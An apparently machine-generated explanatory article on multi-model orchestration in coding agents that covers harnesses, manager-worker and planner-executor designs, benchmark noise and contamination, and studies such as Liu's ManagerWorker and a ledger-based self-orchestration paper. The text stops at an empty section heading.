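# Multi-model orchestration in agentic coding: planners, workers and auditors, and how reliable they are

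## How coding agents divide work between models

In multi-model orchestration, one language model plans or manages a programming task and other models write the code or check it. The practice grew out of coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex that take a request in plain English and change a software project's files to carry it out. It is now an ordinary product feature. In October 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub made Copilot Fusion generally available, which chooses and coordinates models so that the developer doesn't have to (GitHub, 2026). It is less clear whether several models do better than one good model working alone. To follow the evidence, a reader needs to know what an agent does at each step, what one model can pass to another, and how benchmarks score the result.

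### One agent, one bug

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The model outputs a requested action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the source code of eleven harnesses, the smallest of which is mini-SWE-agent, at about a hundred lines. Its loop queries the model, runs the command in the reply, appends the output to a list of messages and repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run hits a limit.

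The following bug is invented, based on a small example in *AECP* (2026), a study by Xue, Wang and colleagues of agents that write code in teams. A web application has a function, getUserProfile, that returns None (Python's value for "nothing") when a user does not exist. The page that displays profiles reads a name from whatever the function returns. A visitor files an issue saying that opening a deleted account's profile gives a server error instead of a "not found" page.

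The harness sends the model standing instructions, a list of tools and the text of the issue. The model replies with a search for "profile", and the harness appends the matching lines. The model opens views.py, finds the line that reads the name, writes a short test that requests a deleted user's page, and runs it. The test crashes, as the visitor reported. The model adds two lines to return a "not found" page when the function returns None, runs the test again and stops. The patch is the difference between the old and new files.

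Models read and write in tokens, fragments of a few letters each, and providers charge by the token. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the harness resends the whole history every time. If the opening text is 3,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000, the model reads 21,000 tokens on the tenth call and 120,000 across all ten. Providers discount recently processed text through a prompt cache, but the history still fills the context window, the most text a model can consider at once. Seven of the eleven harnesses use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Another remedy is to give a bounded job to a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts with its own context window. The subagent usually returns only a short report, and it can run on the same model or a different one.

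### The same bug in three arrangements

Suppose the bug goes to a manager model that has workers. In the purest version of this setup, the manager opens no files. It writes a brief asking a worker model to find where the application displays profiles and what happens for a missing user, report the file and line, and change nothing. The worker starts from that brief, runs the searches, reads perhaps four files and answers in a paragraph. The manager then writes a second brief, telling a worker to return a "not found" page from views.py when getUserProfile gives back None, and to run the tests. That worker also replies with a paragraph, perhaps with the patch attached. The models pass each other very little information. In the open-source harness OpenCode, the manager gets only the worker's final message. Codex can give a new worker the manager's full history or only its last few turns, after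 stripping out the tool calls and the reasoning.

A planner and an executor need only one hand-off. The planner reads the issue and as much of the code as it needs, then writes a plan: check for None in views.py, return "not found", and add a test for a deleted account. The executor receives the issue and the plan, then runs the ordinary loop alone, sending nothing back to the planner. If the executor finds that the application already has a shared handler for missing pages, it must either depart from the plan or follow it and produce a clumsier fix, and it can't query the planner about the reasons for the plan.

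When a set-up uses an auditor, one agent fixes the bug from start to finish. A second model then reads the issue, the patch and perhaps the test output, and either approves the patch or raises objections. A useful objection would be that the settings page also calls getUserProfile and still crashes. The agent then revises the patch to address the objection. In some set-ups, the auditor instead reviews the plan before the agent changes any files.

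### What splitting buys and what it costs

The simplest argument for splitting work between models is price. A large model costs several times as much per token as a small one, and a small model can often handle the searching and test reruns that make up a good part of any bug fix. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models to balance performance* (2026) reports that Fusion scored two points lower than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code but cost $5.59 per task, against $11.42 for Opus. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* reports that in the company's own tests, the September preview came within 1.5 points of the older Opus 5 at 36% lower cost on DeepSWE, a benchmark of fixes in large codebases.

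Fusion used only about half as many tokens as Opus 5.5, and both systems cost just under 80 cents per million tokens. On these figures, Fusion's saving came almost entirely from using fewer tokens rather than cheaper ones, so it does little to confirm the price argument. The calculation is crude because it combines cached and uncached tokens, and the two systems ran in different harnesses. Fusion can also send an easy task straight to a cheap model, which saves money without models working together.

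Extra calls reduce the savings from cheaper tokens. The manager has to read reports and write briefs, and text the manager had already cached may be billed at full price when a new worker reads it. Claude Code passes the parent's instructions to a subagent word for word so that the cache still applies.

A second argument for dividing work is that each agent has less context to handle. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, argues that an agent that sees only the database code writes better database code than one working with the entire project. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements. *SWE-Edit* (2026) measured the effect of adding a separate editor subagent that runs the small model GPT-5-mini. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, rose from 69.9% to 72.0%, averaged over three runs.

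Information is lost at every hand-off. If a worker notices the settings page while searching but leaves it out of its paragraph, the manager won't know about it. Xue and colleagues measured the effect on much larger jobs, 104 tasks of building a Python library from a written description. When a leader and three workers exchanged free-form messages, repeated exploration took 26.8% of the tokens, and rework after incompatible decisions took another 22.2%. They then made agents communicate only through structured records that the harness delivers and checks. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average test pass rate by 10.6% over a single agent and by 28.2% over the free-form team, so the free-form team did worse than the single agent. A two-line bug fix has fewer hand-offs that can go wrong, but it also has less to gain from dividing the work.

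The model that wrote a patch is badly placed to assess it, because whatever misreading caused a mistake is still in its history. An auditor starts without that history, and one from another company may have different blind spots. But an audit adds at least one model call to every task, even when the patch was already right, and a mistaken objection can lead the agent to abandon a good fix.

All three arrangements also take time. In Mistral's harness, Mistral Vibe, the parent agent waits for its subagent to finish. Running workers in parallel can save some of that time, but almost none of the work on the profile bug can be done in parallel.

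### How the benchmarks score

SWE-bench, the oldest of the benchmarks relevant here, uses real issues from public Python projects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the model gets the issue and the code and produces a patch, and the scorer applies the patch and runs the project's hidden tests. For the invented bug, one test would request a deleted user's page, failing before the fix and passing after it, while others would check that ordinary profiles still display. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which all the hidden tests pass.

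SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, chosen to be cheap to run. Under SWE-bench's published rules, every reference fix changes at most three places in a single file, so the profile bug would qualify. Strong models now have little room to improve on Lite. In a study cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), the best pairing of model and harness succeeded in 97.8% of its attempts on a sample of 30 Lite tasks. Contamination is also a concern because the fixes are public and can end up in training data. OpenAI stopped using the related SWE-bench Verified for that reason in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

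Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder, with 1,865 problems from 41 projects and reference fixes that average 107 lines across 4.1 files. The best score on the public part in their paper was 43.6%. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the same audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description omits, and others are so loose that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

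Terminal-Bench sets broader jobs in a command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. In May the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of them (Terminal-Bench, 2026). In one, the instructions specified one dialect of a database language, but the tests required another. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points and left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. The stable ranking is mildly reassuring for anyone comparing a team with a single agent on the same flawed tasks, but the absolute scores are less trustworthy.

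Differences between harnesses can distort comparisons even more. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 36.9% in Terminus 2, a plainer harness. When a multi-model system beats a single model running in a different harness, the gain may therefore come entirely from the harness rather than the added model. The same caution applies to the most striking recent result, Copilot Fusion's lead on the successor benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.1. In late November 2026, it scored 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each.

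### Why one run per task is noisy

An agent run twice on the same tasks will solve a somewhat different set each time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten full passes for each configuration of three open models and two harnesses. The best and worst passes of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature (which controls randomness) to zero did not eliminate the variation, because parallel hardware introduces small numerical differences. Two runs typically diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then approach the problem differently. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature zero.

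Scores vary most from run to run on small benchmarks. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and tasks are independent, its score on *n* tasks has a standard deviation of √(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *n*. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and always solves or always fails each of the other 59. Its score on one run then has a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the difference between two such agents, run once each, has one of about 4.4. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to about 2 points. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard uses five attempts per task and prints a margin of roughly two points beside each score.

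Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and a gain of 1 point about 36. By that standard, the 2.1-point gain in *SWE-Edit* is plausible but not quite established. Its three runs agreed to the decimal, but three is a small sample for estimating how much results vary.

Because an agent's results vary randomly between runs, a team of models ought also to beat a single agent that is given several attempts. One model in the Bjarnason study solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% is a ceiling, because reaching it requires a way to recognise the successful attempts. Still, if a team makes five times as many model calls and solves a few percentage points more tasks, the gain may not come from division of labour.

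### From role play to a standard design

Early systems divided work in ways that are still used, but they ran on models that are now outdated, so their scores are no guide to current models. In 2023, MetaGPT gave agents job titles from a software company, such as product manager, architect and engineer, and ChatDev organized a similar role play as a chain of chats. Usually one model played every role. In 2024, the coding tool Aider added an architect mode, in which one model describes a change and a second, the editor, turns the description into file edits. Plan-and-Act, from 2025, trained a planner and an executor separately for tasks on websites.

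Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026 can run several agents. In eight, the core product includes a parent agent that starts workers: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands, Hermes, OpenCode and OpenClaw. Pi needs an extension to do this. Mini-SWE-agent and Aider are single-agent. Aider counts as single-agent despite its architect mode, presumably because neither of the mode's two models runs its own tool loop.

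Of the eight coding agents, only Claude Code, Codex and (if the user configures it) Hermes have a coordinator mode in the strict sense, where a lead agent directs a group of workers. Claude Code's lead agent moves through research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and its workers get a fixed list of 16 tools. Mistral Vibe allows only one kind of subagent, which explores the code, and runs these subagents one at a time. Read-only plan modes and caps on turns or spending are common.

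Claude Code and OpenHands let a worker's definition name its own model, but source code doesn't show how often developers pair an expensive model with a cheap one. Some of the similarity between harnesses comes from copying. Barbaste and colleagues take their shared structure as strong evidence of convergent evolution among independent codebases, but they also describe OpenHands's delegation tool as conspicuously like Claude Code's and quote Hermes's code crediting OpenClaw for the design of its orchestrator prompt. mini-SWE-agent, which has no workers, had a reported score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified in spring 2026, compared with 77.6% for OpenHands, though the two ran on different models.

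## A strong manager directing a cheap worker on SWE-bench Lite

The price argument for splitting work assumes that a large model can hand the searching and editing to a small one without losing much quality. Liu tested this in March 2026 in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, using a system called ManagerWorker. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the manager, and the worker was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which Liu could use for free through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Liu ran 200 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The pair solved 62% of them, compared with 60% for Sonnet alone and 51% for GPT-5-mini alone.

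Liu concludes that a strong manager can make a cheap worker perform as well as an expensive agent, but only if there is a real capability gap between manager and worker. Liu attributes the benefit to directing the worker rather than reviewing its patches. The improvement is probably real but smaller than the headline suggests, and the claim that a weak manager does harm is based on a single task.

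### From issue to patch

Only the worker can open files or run commands. The manager reads and writes text, and it starts with only the issue. Its first prompt is to act as a senior engineer and propose two or three investigations that a junior engineer could carry out. For the deleted-account bug, these might be to find which function builds the profile page, what getUserProfile returns for a missing user, and how other pages handle missing records. The pipeline accepts at most three tasks at a time. In an early run without that cap, one manager issued 317 exploration tasks for a single bug and crashed the system.

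Workers carry out the tasks in parallel, and each sends back a written report instead of the files. The manager reads the issue and the reports, then either asks for one to three more investigations or writes a plan. After the third round, it has to write the plan. The plan gives the cause of the bug, the places to change and the things to leave alone. It also gives the exact new code, ideally as passages to find and replace, so the manager can write most of the patch without having seen the file.

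A worker then gets the issue and the plan, with instructions to follow the plan on what to fix and where but use its own judgment on the details. It reads the files, edits them and outputs the patch. The prompt doesn't mention running the project's tests. The manager reads the patch and either approves it or asks for changes. On the second and third attempts, the worker must apply the manager's corrections exactly and change nothing else. Its prompt still includes the original plan but no longer includes the issue. If three attempts produce no valid patch, the system submits the best partial result or an empty patch.

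With three exploration tasks per round, the shortest route takes three manager calls and four worker sessions, and the longest takes seven manager calls and twelve worker sessions. Ordinary code enforces the order and the limits, so the manager never has to decide when to end exploration for good. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a similarly restricted manager that can only delegate or finish and never acts on the environment directly.

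### What 200 tasks can show

Liu compared five configurations. The token counts are Liu's estimates per task.

| Configuration | Solved | Rate | Sonnet tokens | GPT-5-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet manages GPT-5-mini, full pipeline | 124 of 200 | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Sonnet alone | 120 of 200 | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| Sonnet only reviews GPT-5-mini's patches | 106 of 199 | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
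| GPT-5-mini alone | 101 of 200 | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5-mini manages GPT-5-mini | 21 of 50 | 42% | 0 | 75,000 |

On the 50 tasks in the bottom row, GPT-5-mini alone solved 22, or 44%.

The gain over the worker alone is 11.5 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.505 × 0.495/200), or about 4.9 points, so the gain is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifty. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more exact, but Liu gives one only for the pipeline and Sonnet alone, on 50 tasks. There, both solved 28, the pipeline alone solved four more and Sonnet alone solved one more. (An appendix lists five for the pipeline.)

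A more awkward problem is that Liu compared different wordings of the worker's prompt on 50 of the benchmark tasks and then appears to have counted those tasks in the final score. On those 50, the pipeline solved 32 tasks and GPT-5-mini alone solved 22, a lead of 20 points. On the other 150, the pipeline solved 92 and GPT-5-mini solved 79, a lead of 8.7 points, or only about 1.5 standard errors. The smaller lead is the better guide to performance on new tasks, and it's still a worthwhile gain if it holds up.

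The pipeline and Sonnet alone are statistically tied. They differ by four tasks, or 0.4 standard errors, and the data are compatible with the pipeline being anywhere from about 8 points worse than Sonnet to 12 points better. A tie is good enough if the pipeline is much cheaper.

### When the cheap worker is cheap

The pipeline uses more than twice as many tokens as Sonnet alone, so any saving depends on the price of the worker's tokens. If a thousand Sonnet tokens cost 1 unit and a thousand GPT-5-mini tokens cost *r* units, the pipeline costs 6.6 + 60*r* units and Sonnet alone costs 30. The pipeline is therefore cheaper when GPT-5-mini tokens cost less than 39% of the Sonnet price. At a tenth of the Sonnet price, the pipeline costs 12.6 units, 58% less than Sonnet alone. At half the price, it costs 36.6 units, more than Sonnet alone.

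Liu estimated these counts from typical prompt sizes and session lengths rather than measuring billed usage. The 60,000 worker tokens look low. GPT-5-mini uses about 15,000 tokens when it fixes a bug alone, so 60,000 equals four sessions of that size, the minimum for a full set of three exploration tasks. Twelve such sessions would use 180,000 tokens, and the break-even price would fall to 13% of Sonnet's. An exploration session is probably shorter than a complete fix, so the true count would be between 60,000 and 180,000. The 30,000 tokens for Sonnet alone also seem low if they are meant to include the history that a harness resends at every step.

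An earlier experiment, which reports costs in dollars, is less favorable to planning. Gandhi, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation*, ran all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks through a simple system that retrieves a few relevant files and asks a model for a patch. GPT-4o-mini alone solved 15% for $4.53. With a plan from the stronger o4-mini, it solved 29% for $29.68. But o4-mini alone solved 45% for $33.33, so the pair saved about a tenth of the cost and solved about a third fewer tasks. When o4-mini instead wrote the patch once, and GPT-4o-mini stepped in only if the patch was badly formatted, the pair solved 42% for $25.34, which was both cheaper and more successful than having o4-mini write a plan.

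Liu's result may differ because the manager writes more of the patch. Liu's manager supplies exact replacements and can correct the worker's attempts, while Gandhi and colleagues told the planner not to produce code. The models are also a generation apart, and GPT-5-mini is a far better worker than GPT-4o-mini.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether repeated attempts could match a plan, a control that Liu's experiment lacks. ManagerWorker lets GPT-5-mini try up to three times and uses about four times as many GPT-5-mini tokens as the unmanaged worker, which Liu never gave the same number of attempts or tokens. In the earlier study, GPT-4o-mini got enough repeated attempts to cost about as much as o4-mini. It solved 14% to 16% of the tasks, depending on how the system picked among the patches, and would have solved only 22% with a perfect judge. With the plan, the system solved 29%, more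 than repeated attempts could have achieved, at least for that pair of models.

### Directing and reviewing

Liu built a minimal version of about 50 lines to separate the effect of direction from that of oversight. The worker attempts the fix freely, then the manager reviews the patch and a summary of the worker's actions. They repeat this until the manager approves or the rounds run out. This review-only loop solved 53% of the tasks, about half a standard error above the worker alone. The full pipeline scored 8.7 points higher than the review-only loop, a difference of 1.8 standard errors.

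That comparison is flawed because Liu changed the review-only loop during the evaluation. The original version solved 26 of the first 49 tasks. Liu then let the manager see more of the surrounding code, and the loop solved 30 of the next 51. After Liu also relaxed the limits on the worker's execution, it solved 33 of 52. With no further changes, it then solved only 17 of the last 47. The final version might have solved more of the early tasks than the earlier versions did, which would narrow the gap to the full pipeline.

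Liu attributes the late drop to harder tasks and argues that structured exploration copes with them better than review does. The running totals give little support to that argument, because the full pipeline's lead over the loop hardly grew in the second half, which contained the hardest batch. The pipeline solved 64 of the first hundred tasks and 60 of the second hundred, while the loop solved 56 of 100 and then 50 of 99.

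A study with no reviewer gives better evidence that direction helps. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran one fixed worker, the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, inside Claude Code on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The worker solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of nearly five standard errors. Part of that gain may come from extra exploration, since the planner had up to 500 turns to look through the code before the worker's 100 turns began. Still, a plan can help a weak worker a great deal without any follow-up.

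Reviewing may still be useful. Liu never ran the full pipeline without its review step, and the results for different prompts suggest that second attempts matter. On the 50 tuning tasks, the pipeline solved 26 (52%) with strict instructions in every round, 27 (54%) with loose instructions in every round, and 32 (64%) with loose instructions followed by strict ones. That lead of five or six tasks is about one standard error, and Liu calls the 50-task results directional.

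The count of empty patches is firmer evidence. Strict instructions left eight tasks with no patch, because the worker could not adapt when the manager had misjudged the code. Loose instructions left five, and the mixed strategy left none. A difference as large as eight to none would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Since the all-loose and mixed strategies give identical instructions on the first attempt, any true difference between them must arise on the retries. According to Liu, the first attempt shows the manager what the code really looks like, so it can then write precise corrections.

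### Does the manager have to be stronger?

When GPT-5-mini managed another copy of itself, it wrote plans that looked sensible but were wrong. Some named files that did not exist. Others proposed reasonable changes that missed the cause of the bug or misread what the workers had reported. The workers carried out the plans anyway, and each new round tended to produce another wrong approach. The arrangement used about five times as many tokens as GPT-5-mini alone.

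Liu takes this as proof that a manager-worker structure does net harm when the manager is no more capable than the worker. But the measured loss is 21 solved tasks against 22, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from serious harm to a moderate benefit. The comparison between managers is more informative. On the same 50 tasks, the same worker solved 32 when directed by Sonnet and 21 when directed by GPT-5-mini, a gap of 2.3 standard errors. Liu had used those tasks to choose prompts for the Sonnet pairing, which probably widened the gap somewhat.

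So the quality of the manager seems to matter. But none of Liu's configurations has Sonnet managing Sonnet, so they don't show whether the manager must be better than its worker. If that pairing also beat Sonnet alone, good direction would help even when the manager is no better than the worker.

Several other results support this. In the experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues, the worker gained 5.4 points from a plan it had written itself, so there was no capability gap between planner and worker. Its own plans also added 1.4 and 1.8 points in two other harnesses. Each of those gains is small enough to be noise, but together they are weak evidence against the idea that having the worker direct itself only adds overhead. A larger gap didn't reliably help either. With plans from Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model overall, the worker scored 54% to 56%, slightly below the 57.8% it scored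 with plans from Sonnet 4.5, possibly because Sonnet's plans spelled out steps that Opus's left implicit.

A gap in ability between manager and worker is not enough to improve results, either. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini solved three times as many tasks as the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but its plans left the smaller model's resolve rate unchanged at 4.7%. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter manager scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters respectively. The manager's absolute ability explains these cases better than its lead over the worker does.

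Liu also notes an opposite finding, that weak managers with strong workers beat teams of equals by 31% on certain benchmarks. This result comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), although Liu credits other authors. In that study, centrally managed teams did slightly worse than single agents on SWE-bench Verified, with only 20 tasks per setting.

### What a plan can carry

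A plan seems to help a weak worker most by telling it where to look. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorted failed SWE-bench runs by the earliest step that went wrong. In its failed runs, a 30-billion-parameter model usually didn't find the right file, while larger models mostly reached the right lines and then wrote a bad patch.

To measure how much the plan helped, Gandhi and colleagues scored each patch from 0 to 100 on how well the files it changed matched those in the reference fix. GPT-4o-mini scored 79 alone and 86 with o4-mini's plan, slightly above the 84 that o4-mini reached itself. When they scored the exact lines changed, the plan raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 30 to 44, compared with 48 for o4-mini. With the plan, GPT-4o-mini was thus almost as good as o4-mini at finding where to make changes, but it solved only 29% of the tasks, compared with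 o4-mini's 45%. The remaining gap came mostly from GPT-4o-mini's weaker ability to write the correct change.

Whether the manager and worker belong to the same model family may also matter. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), a study of generating code for graphics processors, found that plans from strong models helped weak ones more when both came from the same family. Liu's manager and worker came from different companies.

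A further difficulty in ManagerWorker is that the manager plans from summaries, which can omit details a fix needs. In one astropy task, the fix needed a parameter called start_line that no exploration report had mentioned, and the plan left it out. The pipeline solved the task only when the worker added the parameter on its own. In a repeat run with the same code and models, the worker missed it and the task failed. More exploration can't reliably prevent such omissions, because the manager has to know what to ask about. The loose first attempt helps by letting the worker depart from the plan when the code requires it.

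### The manager that found the bug already fixed

Liu let the manager read the code in early versions and reports that this made results worse. The manager opened a file, compared it with its apparent prior knowledge of the project and responded that the fix was already in place. Versions with file access solved zero or one of five development tasks. A text-only version solved two, and one that could also request more exploration solved three.

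Five tasks are far too few to support a design rule, and the versions may have differed in other ways. Liu's descriptions of version 5 are also hard to reconcile, since he lists it as having file access but elsewhere says its manager worked from exploration reports. One run of that version solved five of ten tasks, and another solved four. In a much larger experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues let planners explore the code freely, and their plans still produced the 15-point gain. Those planners wrote one plan and never had to delegate investigations, so their role was not identical to that of Liu's manager. But file access clearly doesn't ruin a strong model's plans in general.

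Memorization might explain the false reports of a finished fix. A model trained on the public fixes could confuse the repaired file from its training data with the broken one in its context. Memorization would also help a text-only manager, which could name the right file before any worker had looked at the code.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, showed that such memories are common. They revealed SWE-bench Verified issues piece by piece to models that had no access to the code. Every model they tested produced details that were not in the prompt, such as the affected files or the logic of the repair, on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, each model recalled parts of the actual patch or tests. They did not test Sonnet 4.6, and they used Verified rather than Lite, but Verified and Lite are both subsets of SWE-bench.

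The issue text can also contain the complete solution, as it did for about a third of the issues in a manual analysis of 251 SWE-bench patches cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). A manager can copy such a fix from the issue without much skill at directing a worker.

### Liu's explanation from training

Liu attributes all these failures to the way companies train models as solo agents, which read files, edit code, run commands and reason about the results in one continuous session. A manager has to reason without acting, and a worker has to act without rethinking the task, so both roles conflict with that training.

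The examples fit this account reasonably well. In a variant where the manager directed every step, it sometimes asked an imaginary user to approve file access, even though it had been told it could not read files. At other times it described a fix without sending a worker to make it. Even strong managers tended to write instructions that were too narrow, such as reading certain lines of a file, or too vague, such as fixing the bug. When GPT-5-mini, as a worker, was asked to investigate how two parts of Django interact, it often replied with a description of what it planned to read. It was reliable only when it received one specific instruction at a time. Liu thinks the pipeline works because the manager only has to produce text and the worker only has to use tools within a narrow task, while program code handles the transitions between phases.

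But Liu examined no training data and trained no models. The explanation also fits almost any outcome, because a role can be labeled close to or far from the training after seeing whether it works. It also doesn't explain why Sonnet could manage a worker and GPT-5-mini could not, if both learned to work alone. Liu answers that weaker models have not yet acquired the skill of directing, but this nearly restates the result.

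Thangarajah and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained their Qwen worker on 576 successful runs in which another model planned and then carried out a fix. Its resolve rate rose from 42.8% to 52.8% without a plan and to 55.8% with its own plan, about as high as with a plan from Opus 4.5. Planning behaviour can evidently improve with a small amount of training. However, they did not train a comparison model on runs without plans, and all the training runs came from Claude Code. Without a plan, the trained model gained 10 points in Claude Code but only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent, so much of the improvement may come from familiarity with one harness. The model also learned to plan for itself, which is different from briefing another model.

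A direct test would train a model on transcripts of good delegation, then compare how well it and its untrained original manage the same worker under the same prompts and limits. *SWE-Manager* (2026) makes a similar comparison by replacing a trained 8-billion-parameter manager with its untrained base model or GPT-5 while keeping the other agents fixed. Its design would need adapting because its manager chooses between proposed fixes and does not write briefs. If Liu is right, delegation training should improve a model's managing much more than its solo coding, and the trained manager should keep delegating even when it can open files.

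The same experiment could check for memorization by running on disguised repositories. Chen and colleagues' method renames a project's files and functions, reorders its code and rewrites parts of it without changing what the code does. This lowered the scores of ordinary agents by 6 to 14 points on SWE-bench Verified, but did not lower them on tasks created after the models' release. If Sonnet's advantage as a manager shrank sharply on a disguised project while GPT-5-mini's solo score held steady, much of the apparent benefit of Sonnet's direction in Liu's results would come from memorization.

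## Tests of the manager role across many models

ManagerWorker gave the managed worker extra attempts and tokens, so it can't separate the value of a manager from the value of extra computation. Four broader studies help separate the two. A manager often raises a model's score, but it also usually multiplies token use, and the advantage tends to shrink or disappear when a single agent gets the same token budget. The studies also suggest that the manager doesn't always have to be the stronger model.

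### A ledger in place of a long history

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Self-Orchestration with Ledger-Based Control for Improved LLM Coding Performance*, removed the capability gap by using the same model in every role. They tested on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest puzzles. Each puzzle comes with a few sample inputs and outputs, hidden tests check the program, and there is no existing code to explore. The August 2026 version of the paper covered nine models, ranging from 9 billion to about 2.8 trillion parameters, and a September revision added two more.

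The ledger is a set of shared files containing a plan, a task list, notes and the best program so far. The manager reads the puzzle and writes the plan, and a brainstorming call records ideas about the algorithm. The manager then loops, each time reading the files, updating the task list and starting a new worker on the most useful next task. In the newer version of the system, a checking step runs the program on the sample cases. The loop ends when the manager judges the puzzle solved, or after ten worker rounds. Every call starts with a fresh context, so progress is kept only in the files, and no call's context fills up with earlier false starts.

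On one puzzle, the open model Qwen3.8-27B working alone found the right approach but used up its 250,000-token limit questioning edge cases and never produced a program. With the ledger, it wrote that approach into the plan and a worker implemented it, using five calls in total. The managed version solved this puzzle in all five passes through the benchmark, while the model alone never solved it.

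### Which models gained

The baseline is the same model answering once, without tools or a loop. These are the revised scores, with the models' built-in reasoning on and a limit of 128,000 output tokens per call.

| Model | Passes | Alone | With manager | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 66.8% | 92.4% | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 70.4% | 81.2% | +10.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 80.8% | 88.0% | +7.2 |
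| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 5 | 84.2% | 93.0% | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 88.4% | 92.0% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 26% | 44% | +18 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 62% | 69% | +7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 88% | 95% | +7 |

The gains measured over five passes are well established. In 47 of Terra's 500 attempts, only the managed version succeeded, while in 11 only the single call did. The single-pass results are less certain because scores vary by about 4.5 points from pass to pass.

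Gao and colleagues conclude that the manager helps most where the model alone is weakest. That is roughly true in percentage points, but a model that already solves 88% of the puzzles can gain only 12 points. The manager eliminated 77% of the failures for Qwen3.8-27B, 36% for Luna, 38% for Terra, 56% for Flash-Next and 31% for DeepSeek. Apart from Qwen3.8-27B, these shares show little sign that weaker models benefit more.

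Some of the gains also depend on correcting the grader. LiveCodeBench's standard grader wrongly failed programs that read their input in one way, and models differ in how often they write such programs. Under the standard grader, Terra gained 2.8 points from the manager, compared with 7.2 after the corrections.

Adding a manager had more extreme effects when the models' built-in reasoning was off. Kimi K3 rose from 33% to 76% in a single pass. But it scored 86% alone with reasoning on, so turning on reasoning helped it more than adding a manager. The same was true of MiniMax-M3, which scored 40% with a manager and no reasoning, and 62% alone with reasoning. For these models, a manager seems to partly substitute for planning they can do internally.

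Qwen3.6-35B was the only model whose score fell. With reasoning off, it dropped from 35% to 27% in one pass, but over five passes with a lower token limit it lost only 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On one puzzle, the brainstorming call rejected the fast method the model had used when working alone, because it seemed too error-prone. The manager chose a slower method, and the worker's implementation had a bug.

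With reasoning on, the same model scored 18 points higher with a manager, mostly because it finished more answers. Alone, it returned a program for 34 of the 100 puzzles before running out of tokens, and with a manager it returned 68. Of the programs it returned, 76% were right without the manager and 65% with it. The extra programs may have been for harder puzzles, but there is no evidence here that the manager made the model's programs more accurate.

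### What the extra tokens bought

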